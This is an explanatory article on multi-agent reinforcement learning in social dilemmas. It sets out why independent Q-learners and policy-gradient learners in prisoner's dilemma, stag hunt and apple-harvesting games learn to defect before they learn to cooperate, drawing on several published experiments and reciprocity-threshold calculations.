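# Why independent reinforcement learners discover defection before cooperation

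## The games, the learners and what it means for defection to come first

Reinforcement learning trains a program, or agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, collects a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have earned more of it. Often several agents train in the same environment at once. Researchers call an agent an independent learner (or sometimes a "naive learner") if it learns only from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. When everyone would gain from cooperating but each agent has some reason not to, independent learners usually learn early in training to defect, and learn to cooperate late or never.

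The standard model of such a situation is the prisoner's dilemma, which most accounts credit to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the two wanted to find out whether people would learn to reach what game theorists now call a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In 1950 they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not settle into the constant defection that the theory prescribed, although simple learning programs often do.

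### Two games and two reasons to defect

Each of two players either cooperates or defects, which makes four payoffs. Both players get R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma when the payoffs meet four conditions:

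1. R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S, so mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S, so cooperating together beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The fourth condition creates the dilemma, and its two halves describe different motives for defecting. Greed is T − R, the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses both words only for these payoff differences, without implying emotion, which suits learning programs.

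The table gives a player's own payoff in a prisoner's dilemma and in a stag hunt.

| Own move | Prisoner's dilemma, partner cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma, partner defects | Stag hunt, partner cooperates | Stag hunt, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 4 | P = 1 | T = 3 | P = 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so greed and fear both equal 1. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, but two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3. The same payoffs arise if a cooperator gives up c = 1 to provide the partner with a benefit b = 3, and every player also receives 1 regardless of the outcome. A lone cooperator then gets −1 + 1 = 0, and two cooperators get 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 each.

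The stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Here T − R is −1, so there is no greed. A player who is sure the partner will cooperate does best to cooperate too, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects the partner to defect loses 1 by cooperating. The stag hunt is a useful control because if learners defect there too, greed cannot be the explanation.

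### Playing the same partner again

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play the game repeatedly, so a move can depend on earlier moves. How the game ends affects whether the players have a reason to cooperate. If both know that round 100 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, since nothing follows. No move in round 99 can then affect round 100, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

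The argument fails without a last round to reason back from. Theorists therefore usually assume that another round always follows with some fixed probability or, almost equivalently in mathematical terms, that a reward one round later is worth only a fraction γ of the same reward now, where γ is called the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 30. Defecting from the start brings 4 once and 1 per round after that, for a discounted total of 13. Cooperation is therefore the best reply, and two players who both use this partner's strategy are in equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because cooperating with such a partner loses 1 each time and doesn't change what the partner does later.

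The partner in that example plays grim trigger, one of four strategies that recur throughout the literature. A player needs to remember at most one round to follow any of them.

| Strategy | After both cooperated | After cooperating with a defector | After defecting on a cooperator | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
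| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Pavlov | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, each copying the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if slips keep happening, their long-run average payoff falls to the average of the four payoffs, which in the game above is 2 per round instead of 3. Two Pavlov players both defect once after the slip and then go back to cooperating. This matters for learning agents because they make random moves by design.

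The repeated game has an enormous number of equilibria, by a result that game theorists call the folk theorem. In one version, for any fraction between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in that fraction of rounds. Limiting the players' memory to one round narrows the possibilities but still leaves several. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* distinguishes four types of symmetric equilibrium among such players: both cooperate, both defect, they alternate, or they use "equalizer" strategies, which fix the partner's payoff at a set level. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) observe in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that equilibrium analysis alone cannot determine which equilibrium a population will reach. Determining that requires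 looking at how the players learn.

### When cooperation takes more than one move

In most environments where researchers train agents, an agent moves, turns and picks things up for hundreds of steps. Cooperation is a property of its whole policy, the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes, rather than a single action it can select. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to cover this case.

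The definition of a sequential social dilemma starts from a Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next given everyone's actions, and a reward for each player. The researcher picks a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperation, policies above the upper one count as defection, and those in between count as neither. The researcher then pairs cooperative and defecting policies in all four combinations and works out each player's expected total of discounted rewards. These totals replace R, P, S and T. If they meet the four conditions from at least some states, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

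This recovers a payoff table from a complicated game, but it leaves out how hard each policy is to find or carry out. In the one-move game, cooperating and defecting are equally easy, while in a sequential game one may be far harder than the other. Learners can train very differently in two games with the same kind of table, as Leibo and colleagues found with their games Gathering and Wolfpack.

### How an independent learner learns

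Much of the research on this subject uses Q-learning. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The number estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and chooses the best available actions from then on. After every step the agent revises one of these numbers:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

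Here r is the reward the agent just received and s′ is its new state. The "max" term is the agent's current estimate of the value of the best action in s′, including all later rewards, and γ discounts it by one step. The sum of r and this discounted term is a new estimate of the same quantity as the old estimate, Q(s, a). The bracket is the difference between the two estimates, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference added to Q(s, a).

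Suppose the state is what both players did in the last round, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Both cooperated, and the agent's estimate for cooperating again is 10, the higher of its two estimates for that state. Both cooperate again, and the agent's reward is 3. The state is unchanged, so the fresh estimate is 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, and the stored estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 10.2. If the partner had defected, the reward would have been 0. If the best estimate in the resulting state were also 10, the stored estimate would have dropped to 9.9.

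The formula has no term for the partner, whose choices affect the learner only through r and s′. When the partner is also learning, the learner's environment keeps changing, which researchers call non-stationarity. Q-learning provably finds the correct values under suitable conditions on α, as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, but that guarantee is for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, so it doesn't apply when the partner is learning too.

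The information in the state determines which strategies an agent can learn. If the state records both players' moves from the last round, there are four states and two actions, so the agent stores eight Q-values, which are enough to encode any row of the strategy table. An agent with no memory has only two Q-values, one per action, and cannot retaliate. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) note in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that early studies often gave the agent only its own previous move, which is not enough to respond to a partner. In large games a table is impractical, so a neural network computes the Q-values instead.

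An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover that another action is better. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Leibo and colleagues started with ε at 1, so play was entirely random at first, and lowered it steadily to 0.1.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy's parameters θ set the probability π(a|s) of each action, and training moves θ in the direction of the average of Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s). Actions that lead to high returns become more probable, and higher returns produce larger increases. An agent that does this with its own rewards, taking the partner's behaviour as given, is still an independent learner.

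### Three claims about defection

"Defection comes first" can mean that agents learn to defect before they learn to cooperate, that learning ends in defection, or that defection is the rational choice. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim that defection comes first means that, during a training run, the first systematic move away from random play is towards defection, and stable cooperation, if it appears, appears later. An untrained agent that picks its moves at random in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates about half the time, but this isn't a cooperative policy because the agent hasn't learned anything yet.

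Learners that defect first may or may not go on to cooperate. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners which start out always defecting can learn Pavlov if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. Their two players share a single set of Q-values, so the proof does not directly cover two agents that learn separately. But Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) found in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* that two learning agents with one round of memory can also come to cooperate, given a high weight on future rewards, little exploration and a small learning rate. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, a population whose members all learn at the same rate converges on always defect, while one with sufficiently varied rates settles on a forgiving version of tit-for-tat.

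A training curve cannot establish that defection is rational, because rationality is a property of choices in a game. Defection is the rational choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma because it dominates cooperation. It is not the only rational choice when the game is repeated indefinitely, or in the stag hunt. A Q-learner also does not reason about dominance. It has no access to the payoff table and learns only from the rewards its own moves bring against its particular partner. The rationality of defection therefore does not explain why such agents defect in a game where cooperation is an equilibrium.

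### Cooperating and reciprocating

"Cooperation" also covers two things that fare very differently under selfish learning. One can cooperate whatever the partner does, or cooperate on the condition that the partner does. Wolfe and Plotkin measure the difference by the degree of reciprocity: the probability that a player cooperates after the partner cooperated, minus the probability that it cooperates after the partner defected. Tit-for-tat scores 1. Always cooperate and always defect both score 0, because neither responds to anything. (Grim trigger and Pavlov also look at the player's own last move, so no single number describes them.)

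Whether a player gains by cooperating depends on its partner's degree of reciprocity, d. If the player raises its long-run rate of cooperation, the partner's rate rises by d times as much. Each extra unit of cooperation loses the player c and brings back b × d, so the player gains exactly when d is greater than c/b, which is 1/3 in the running example. If the partner cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 40% after defection, d is 0.5, and the player loses 1 and gets back 1.5. If the partner is kinder and cooperates 80% of the time even after a defection, d is only 0.1 and the return falls to 0.3. A selfish learner then does best to defect, because the partner's cooperation depends too little on the learner's own behaviour.

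That is why unconditional cooperation cannot last among selfish learners in the prisoner's dilemma. An unconditional cooperator's partner earns 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, so it learns to defect. The cooperator then earns 0 but would earn 1 by defecting, so if it is still learning, it learns to defect too. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, give the exact limit for players who react only to the partner's last move. Full cooperation is an equilibrium if they always answer cooperation with cooperation, and answer defection with cooperation at most a fraction 1 − c/b of the time. In the running example, a player can forgive at most two defections in three. Such a player has to remember the partner's last move, which a player who always cooperates or always defects does not need to do. In the stag hunt, nobody gains by defecting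 on a steady cooperator, so cooperation can last without any threat of retaliation.

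## The order in which behaviours appear during training

Agents that can respond to a partner's last move sometimes learn to reciprocate, but in most recorded training runs they learn to defect long before that. The delay is easiest to measure in populations where agents can leave a partner or choose a new one, because cooperation eventually becomes common there.

### Learners that can leave a partner

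In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) trained 20 Q-learners on a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so the temptation to defect is a little stronger than in the running example. An episode lasts 20 rounds. In each round, every agent plays its partner once and then decides whether to stay or leave. If either leaves, both get new partners at random from the pool of unattached agents. An agent knows nothing about a new partner, but from their second round together it sees the partner's last move. It keeps separate Q-values for first meetings and later ones, so it can learn to defect against strangers and still reciprocate with a partner it has already met.

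Over 20 simulations the researchers distinguished five phases.

| Episodes | First meeting | Later meetings | Staying or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Agents quickly learn to defect | A smaller shift towards defection | After a first meeting, agents stay, or leave only if the partner cooperated |
| 100–10,000 | Defection | Defection spreads further, along with some tit-for-tat | After later meetings, agents leave defectors or leave everyone |
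| 10,000–100,000 | Defection | Unconditional cooperation starts to rise | Leaving defectors and staying with cooperators becomes the main rule for later meetings |
| 100,000–1 million | Defection | Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation overtake defection | The same rule remains in place |
| After 1 million | Mostly defection | A stable mix of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation | Agents mostly stay, or leave only defectors |

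Agents learned to defect on strangers within about 100 episodes, while reciprocal play took at least a thousand times as long to dominate. Cooperation reached about 75% by episode 5 million. Even then, most agents defected when they first met a partner, so cooperation also came late within each partnership. When Russell and colleagues gave the agents a third set of Q-values, for third and later meetings, the agents learned to defect in the first two meetings, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes.

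The early habit of leaving partners who cooperated raises an agent's reward. An agent that has just earned 5 by defecting on a cooperator avoids retaliation by leaving, and its next partner has no information about the defection.

In a control experiment with random matching, the agents quickly learned to defect and cooperation did not emerge. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, the same researchers, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), proved a similar result for simpler agents that have no memory, cooperate with probability x and adjust x by policy gradient. Under random matching, an agent's move does not affect how its later partners behave, so cooperating always lowers its payoff by c and gains it nothing in return. On average, x changes at a rate proportional to −c x²(1 − x)², which is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so the whole population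 drifts to pure defection. The drift is fastest at x = 1/2, where agents are equally likely to cooperate or defect.

How much agents know about a new partner may affect how long the defecting phase lasts. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) ran an earlier version of the experiment with the same payoffs and number of agents, but let each agent see the last move a new partner had made against its previous opponent. Agents learned to defect in the first 500 episodes, and mutual cooperation overtook mutual defection at around episode 20,000, much sooner than in the later study. But the two studies also used different update rules, so the extra information may not explain the whole difference.

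### Learners that can choose a partner

An older experiment, reported in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), used the same payoffs as the running example. At the start of each round, every agent saw everyone's most recent move and then picked an opponent, who could not refuse. Each agent had two neural networks, one for choosing opponents and one for playing, and both learned only from the agent's own payoffs in the game.

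Averaged over 14 runs, training went through four phases:

1. Until about episode 2,500, mutual defection rises.
2. From about 2,500, agents get better at finding opponents who have just cooperated, and they defect on them. Exploitation rises and mutual defection falls steeply, although most agents are still playing the same defecting strategy.
3. From about 5,000, agents learn to retaliate, and exploitation falls. Tit-for-tat spreads, mutual cooperation climbs steadily from about 7,500, and by 10,000 it is the most common outcome.
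4. After about 15,000, most encounters end in mutual cooperation, and tit-for-tat is the most common strategy.

Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the first phase to the agents' inability to choose opponents well. While agents ignore past moves when picking opponents, a record of cooperation doesn't attract anyone. Each game is then effectively separate, so cooperating brings no future reward, and defecting earns 1 more than cooperating.

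The same reasoning helps to explain why exploitation comes before cooperation. Cooperating reduces an agent's immediate reward by 1, so it is worthwhile only if it brings extra games later and those games earn the agent something. In the first phase it brings no extra games. In the second it brings many, but the agents who choose cooperators defect against them, so the cooperators earn 0 from those games. Extra games start to earn cooperators 3 only once some of the agents choosing them also cooperate. The rewards that Anastassacos and colleagues recorded fit this explanation. At episode 2,500, other agents chose the unconditional cooperators far more often than anyone else, but the cooperators earned about as much as the rest.

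In the main runs, agents explored by making a random move in 5% of their games. With more exploration, the population went through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end, and with too little, it failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. Anastassacos and colleagues point out that random moves help a lone cooperator among defectors, because some defectors will occasionally cooperate, but hurt cooperators once everyone is cooperating.

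The researchers tried networks with 32 or more hidden units and reported results for 256, the size that gave the most consistent results, so the neat sequence of phases may be less typical of smaller networks. When paired at random, the agents learned to defect and never learned a cooperative strategy.

Defection also comes first in some populations where agents are spread out in space. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), whose learners also respond to reputation, defectors multiply early when the dilemma is strong because defecting earns more reward in the short run. The surviving clusters of cooperators can then grow and merge until they dominate, but this depends heavily on the starting arrangement.

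### Harvesters that start out harmless

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) seems at first to reverse the order. The researchers trained independent Q-learners with neural networks to collect apples on a shared map. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it takes. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of regrowing an apple if more than four apples surround it and a 1% chance if one or two do. A spot with none around it stays empty for the rest of the episode. Agents can also hit each other with a beam that removes the target from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward.

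Perolat and colleagues call the first phase, which lasts until about episode 900, naïvety. The agents begin by moving at random and pick up apples when they run into them. Apples stay plentiful throughout each episode, and the group's total harvest is close to its peak for all of training. The agents learn to head for areas with more apples and to stop using the beam, which brings them no benefit while food is abundant.

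In the second phase, tragedy, the agents have learned to harvest apples faster than they can grow back. At the low point, they collect less than half as many apples per episode as they did when they moved at random, and about halfway through an episode the apples are gone and cannot regrow.

Recovery starts at about episode 1,500, in a phase that the researchers call maturity. The agents discover that when apples are scarce, they can gain by knocking out a rival that would otherwise take the apples. They gradually start doing this when apples are more plentiful too. With more agents temporarily out of the game, fewer are harvesting at any moment, so the apples last. The total harvest eventually rises slightly above its original level.

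Before they learn to defect, these agents move at random and do little damage only because they rarely reach the apples. This is not cooperation, because a cooperative harvester has to treat a thin patch differently from a thick one, leaving the last few apples so that more can grow. An agent moving at random takes the last apple in a patch as readily as any other if it steps on it.

The damage also depends on the map. On a much smaller map that Perolat and colleagues used for another experiment, a single random player sometimes harvests every apple. The same random movement leaves plenty on the large map, though the policy is no more cooperative there. A better test of cooperation is whether an agent still holds back once it can take more, and these agents did not. As they got better at harvesting during the first phase, they collected their apples earlier in the episode on average, and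 in the second phase they stripped the map of apples.

*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) tests more directly whether skill makes selfish agents more harmful. The experiment kept a set of trained cooperators fixed and replaced defectors that moved at random with defectors that had learned how to move. Welfare fell in seven of ten runs, but the average fall was not clearly different from zero, so the result is only weak evidence that skilled defectors do more harm.

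The recovery in the third phase also involves more than restraint. When Perolat and colleagues removed the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode, even late in training. When only one of twelve agents had the beam, that agent drove the others out of a small territory and harvested sustainably inside it, while the others depleted most of the remaining map. An agent alone on a map also learned to harvest sustainably. These results fit the explanation that leaving an apple to seed others benefits an agent only if other agents are unlikely to take it.

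Whether the recovery happens depends on the learning algorithm. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the fall and recovery with deep Q-learning. When they trained independent agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, the agents overharvested and never recovered under any settings the researchers tried. The researchers suggest that PPO agents may fail to recover because PPO learns only from recent play, which is almost all overharvesting once every agent is doing it. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing only the data that PPO learns from.

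Agents that move randomly at the start of training do not earn a high collective reward in every harvesting experiment. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the comparison agents' collective reward climbs steeply at the start of training and soon peaks, and the trained agents leave hardly any apples by the end of a game. Random movement may be nearly optimal for the group in one version of a game and very poor in another, depending on how easily agents find food by chance.

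### Order, measurement and cause

The order in the harvesting game depends on what counts as defection. Overharvesting becomes severe after about 900 episodes and partly recedes later. Attacks on other agents come last, because the agents first learn not to use the beam and return to it only after the apples have run out. In Gathering, which also has a beam, differences in aggression appear early in training. An agent's own reward is a poor measure of overharvesting or aggression, since the harvesters became more skilled while their rewards fell. Perolat and colleagues therefore tracked the group's total harvest, how late in the episode agents collected their apples, how equally they shared them and how often they were out of the game.

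The prisoner's dilemma experiments are also open to interpretation. In one of Russell and colleagues' simulations, four of the 20 agents had already earned 60 points by episode 100, the exact score for 20 rounds of mutual cooperation, and the researchers interpreted this as full cooperation. Leung and Turrini also found a few such cooperating pairs at episode 100. Isolated cooperation therefore appeared about as early as widespread defection, but cooperation by most of the population took much longer.

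Both studies also classify an agent's strategy by which of two Q-values is higher, however small the difference. An agent that values defecting at 10.1 and cooperating at 10.0 counts as a defector, but under the exploration rule in these experiments it would still cooperate nearly half the time. An early jump in the number of "defectors" can therefore overstate how much behaviour has changed, so it is important to look at the moves agents play as well.

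A training curve can show that defection came first on a given measure, but finding out why requires changing something and retraining. The random-matching controls do this for the later phases. They show that, in these experiments, cooperation takes over only if agents have some choice over whom they play. Early defection happens with or without that choice, so the controls don't explain it.

Leung and Turrini forced every agent to leave defectors and stay with cooperators from the beginning. If agents defected early only because they had not yet learned whom to leave, this should have prevented the early defection. Mutual defection still dominated at first, although it declined sooner than when agents had to learn the rule for themselves. A possible reason, based on the mathematical model of policy-gradient learners, is that leaving a defector helps only if the next partner is likely to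 be more cooperative, which isn't the case when everyone cooperates equally often. Some agents have to become more cooperative than others before the threat of leaving can make cooperation worthwhile.

The usual order also doesn't prove that agents must go through a phase of defection. Bertrand and colleagues' proof describes one route to cooperation that starts from always defecting, but there may be others. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents that could choose their partners, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 for cooperation. When agents saw only a potential partner's last move, mutual cooperation spread rapidly over the first 50,000 rounds of training and held steady. When they saw the last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation again rose first, but exploitation and then mutual defection followed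 before cooperation returned.

Son and colleagues attribute the difference to defectors using longer records to find agents that never retaliate. A single cooperative move doesn't show whether an agent would retaliate, but a longer record does, because an agent that retaliates will usually have some defections in its history. This explains why longer records delayed stable cooperation, but not why Son and colleagues didn't see the initial rise in mutual defection that Anastassacos and colleagues saw. The newer study changed the payoffs, the number of agents and how they learned to choose partners, any of which could be responsible.

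## Why cooperation does not pay against untrained partners

In the partner-choice experiments, agents learned early to defect whether or not they could choose whom to play. A simpler possible explanation is that an agent's partners are also untrained at that stage. An untrained partner doesn't respond to how the agent treats it, so cooperating lowers the agent's own reward without making the partner more likely to cooperate.

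### A partner that moves at random

Suppose the partner in the running example cooperates half the time, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. A learner averages 1.5 per round if it cooperates (3 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest) and 2.5 if it defects (4 in half the rounds and 1 in the rest). This difference of 1 is the cost c, and it is the same however often the partner cooperates.

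Giving weight to future rewards doesn't reduce the advantage of defecting. With γ = 0.9, defecting forever against this partner is worth 2.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 25. Cooperating once and defecting afterwards is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 25 = 24. The difference is still 1 because the partner's later moves are the same either way. Bertrand and colleagues point out that if both players move entirely at random, always defect is the only policy consistent with its own Q-values.

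A learner doesn't know these averages and has to estimate them from single rewards. After one try of each action, cooperation looks better a quarter of the time, because the partner happened to cooperate when the learner cooperated, for a reward of 3, and to defect when the learner defected, for a reward of 1. After 20 tries of each action, cooperation has the higher average reward only about 2% of the time. A learner therefore needs very little experience to find out that defecting earns a higher reward on average, which fits how quickly agents in the earlier experiments learned to defect against strangers.

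In the stag hunt, with the payoffs given earlier, each move earns an average of 2 against a partner that cooperates half the time. A learner with random partners therefore has no reason to prefer either move, and what it learns first depends on whether its partner cooperates slightly more or slightly less than half the time. Unresponsive partners are enough to explain early defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in this stag hunt.

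Once partners begin to respond, the best reply can change. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) treats the game and the partner's current strategy as one fixed environment. For almost all payoffs, discount factors and exploration rates, this environment has exactly one best reply, and an ideal learner with perfect information would move towards it at every step. An actual Q-learner has only samples from that same environment.

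How often a partner cooperates is a poor guide to the best reply. Two unconditional cooperators learn to defect on each other, as explained earlier, but McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) point out in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* that two tit-for-tat players keep cooperating, even though both pairs cooperate equally often at the start.

### How responsive a partner has to be

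Cooperation benefits the learner only if its partner's degree of reciprocity, d, is greater than c/b, which is 1/3 in the running example. Wolfe and Plotkin derive this threshold and show how it affects learning for players with reactive strategies, which depend only on the other player's last move. A player with a reactive strategy cooperates with probability p if the other player just cooperated and with probability q if the other player just defected, and d = p − q. Below, the learner is player 1 and its partner is player 2.

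Let x₁ and x₂ be the fractions of rounds in which the two players cooperate over a very long game. The partner cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection, and with a probability higher by d₂ after a cooperation. Its overall rate of cooperation is therefore

$$x_2 = q_2 + d_2\,x_1$$

The learner receives b whenever the partner cooperates and pays c whenever it cooperates itself, so its average payoff is b x₂ − c x₁. (The extra 1 that every player gets in the running example makes no difference to what the learner should do.) Replacing x₂ with the expression above gives

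$$\pi_1 = b\,q_2 + (b\,d_2 - c)\,x_1$$

The first term is the learner's payoff if it never cooperates. The second is its gain or loss from cooperating, which is a gain only if d₂ is greater than c/b.

A learner with a reactive strategy can't set x₁ directly. It adjusts p₁ and q₁, and a policy-gradient learner moves each one in proportion to its effect on the payoff. Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas for these effects are equivalent to

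$$\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial p_1} = (b\,d_2 - c)\,\frac{x_2}{1 - d_1 d_2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial q_1} = (b\,d_2 - c)\,\frac{1 - x_2}{1 - d_1 d_2}$$

The learner uses p₁ only after the partner cooperates, which happens in a fraction x₂ of rounds, so x₂ appears in the first formula. It uses q₁ in the remaining 1 − x₂. The denominator accounts for the later effects of an extra cooperative move, which makes the partner more likely to cooperate in the next round, which in turn makes the learner more likely to cooperate in the round after that, and so on. As long as both players sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect, the denominator, x₂ and 1 − x₂ are all positive, so the sign of both effects depends only on b d₂ − c.

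When a learner that cooperates half the time faces a partner that also moves at random, d₂ is 0 and the common factor is −1. The gradient is −0.5 for both parameters, so the learner lowers both. The partner described earlier with d₂ = 0.5 cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 40% after defection. Against the same learner, it cooperates in 65% of rounds. The common factor is +0.5, so the gradient is 0.325 for p₁ and 0.175 for q₁, and the learner raises both.

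A responsive partner thus teaches the learner to cooperate more after both cooperation and defection, not specifically to reciprocate. Because the payoff is linear in x₁, the best reply is to cooperate unconditionally with a partner above the threshold and always defect against one below it; at the threshold, every reply earns the same. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) uses this property to sort populations into those that reward cooperation and those that reward defection.

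Before Wolfe and Plotkin's work, researchers who study the evolution of strategies had found that cooperation increases in a population of identical reactive players when p − q is greater than c/b, as *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* recounts. Wolfe and Plotkin apply the same threshold to individuals who learn from their own payoffs and may all have different strategies.

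Discounting makes the condition a little harder to meet, because the partner responds one round after the learner gives up c. The partner's degree of reciprocity must then exceed c/(γb), or about 0.37 in the running example with γ = 0.9.

Exploration makes partners less responsive. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, a player that has learned tit-for-tat still moves at random with probability ε, which reduces its degree of reciprocity from 1 to 1 − ε. In the running example, its partner gains from cooperating only if ε is below 2/3. If all agents begin with ε at 1 and lower it gradually, as Leibo and colleagues' agents did, they cannot gain from cooperating at first, even if their Q-values already favour tit-for-tat.

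### How many random strategies pass the threshold

An untrained agent that chooses every move at random has a degree of reciprocity of 0. One that starts with a random strategy, however, may happen to be responsive. Suppose its p and q are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The possible strategies then form a square, and those with p − q above 1/3 fill a triangle in one corner whose two shorter sides are each 2/3 long. The triangle's area is (1 − 1/3)² / 2 = 2/9, so about 22% of such partners reward cooperation.

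For cooperation to pay for both members of a random pair, both must be in the triangle. This happens in (2/9)² of cases, or about 5%. In about 60% of pairs, neither member is responsive enough, and both learn to cooperate less. In the remaining 35%, one member reciprocates and the other doesn't, so the learners move in opposite directions. The unresponsive one learns to cooperate more, while the reciprocator learns to cooperate less. (These percentages are a calculation from the threshold and do not appear in Wolfe and Plotkin's paper.)

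Wolfe and Plotkin's own simulations use a harsher game, with c/b = 1/2. By the same calculation, 12.5% of random strategies are above that threshold, so both members are above it in about 1.6% of pairs. They simulated 1,000 isolated pairs with random starting strategies and a little random noise in each update. By step 1,240, 98.9% of the pairs were cooperating less than 5% of the time, and the other 1.1% stayed near full cooperation. The 1.6% and 1.1% figures are close partly by luck, since learners can cross the threshold in either direction as they change. Still, the match suggests that most pairs fail to cooperate because they don't start with two reciprocators.

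A learner that plays against a whole population responds to the average of its partners. Wolfe and Plotkin calculated this average for a population spread evenly over all reactive strategies, again with c/b = 1/2. Both components of the gradient are negative for every strategy a learner could have. Even a tit-for-tat player, for whom the pressure to defect is weakest, does better by cooperating a little less.

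The same is true with the running example's milder payoffs, although the pressure on a tit-for-tat player is then less than a quarter as strong as on a player that cooperates at random half the time. Responsive partners influence a tit-for-tat player more than they influence a random player, because each side's cooperation encourages the other's, but there are too few responsive partners to outweigh the rest.

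### A population of 2,500 learners

To see what happens after this first push, Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents with random reactive strategies. At every step, each agent computed its average payoff against the whole population. All agents then moved their p and q in the direction that would raise their payoffs fastest. The researchers kept both parameters between 0.001 and 0.999, so every agent occasionally made an unexpected move.

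The simulation had two versions, which differed in the agents' learning rates. An agent's learning rate sets how far it moves along its gradient. In the first version, every agent had a rate of 0.2. In the second, each agent had its own fixed rate between 0.01 and 0.39, and the rates averaged 0.2. The agents were otherwise identical and equally selfish.

Both populations began with what Wolfe and Plotkin call the collapse of forgiveness. Agents' probability of cooperating after a defection, q, fell, and at first they also became less likely to return cooperation. In both versions, every agent's q eventually reached the minimum of 0.001.

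The populations were then in an unforgiving phase, in which agents differed only in how often they returned cooperation (p). Agents rarely cooperated, so they rarely had any cooperation to return. As a result, p had little effect on their payoffs, and the populations changed slowly.

The two populations then diverged. With equal learning rates, p fell too, and the population ended at always defect. With varied rates, a group of agents close to tit-for-tat had formed by about step 4,500. These agents started to forgive some defections, and the others then moved away from always defect too. By step 5,800, every agent almost always returned cooperation, and the agents forgave 41% of defections on average.

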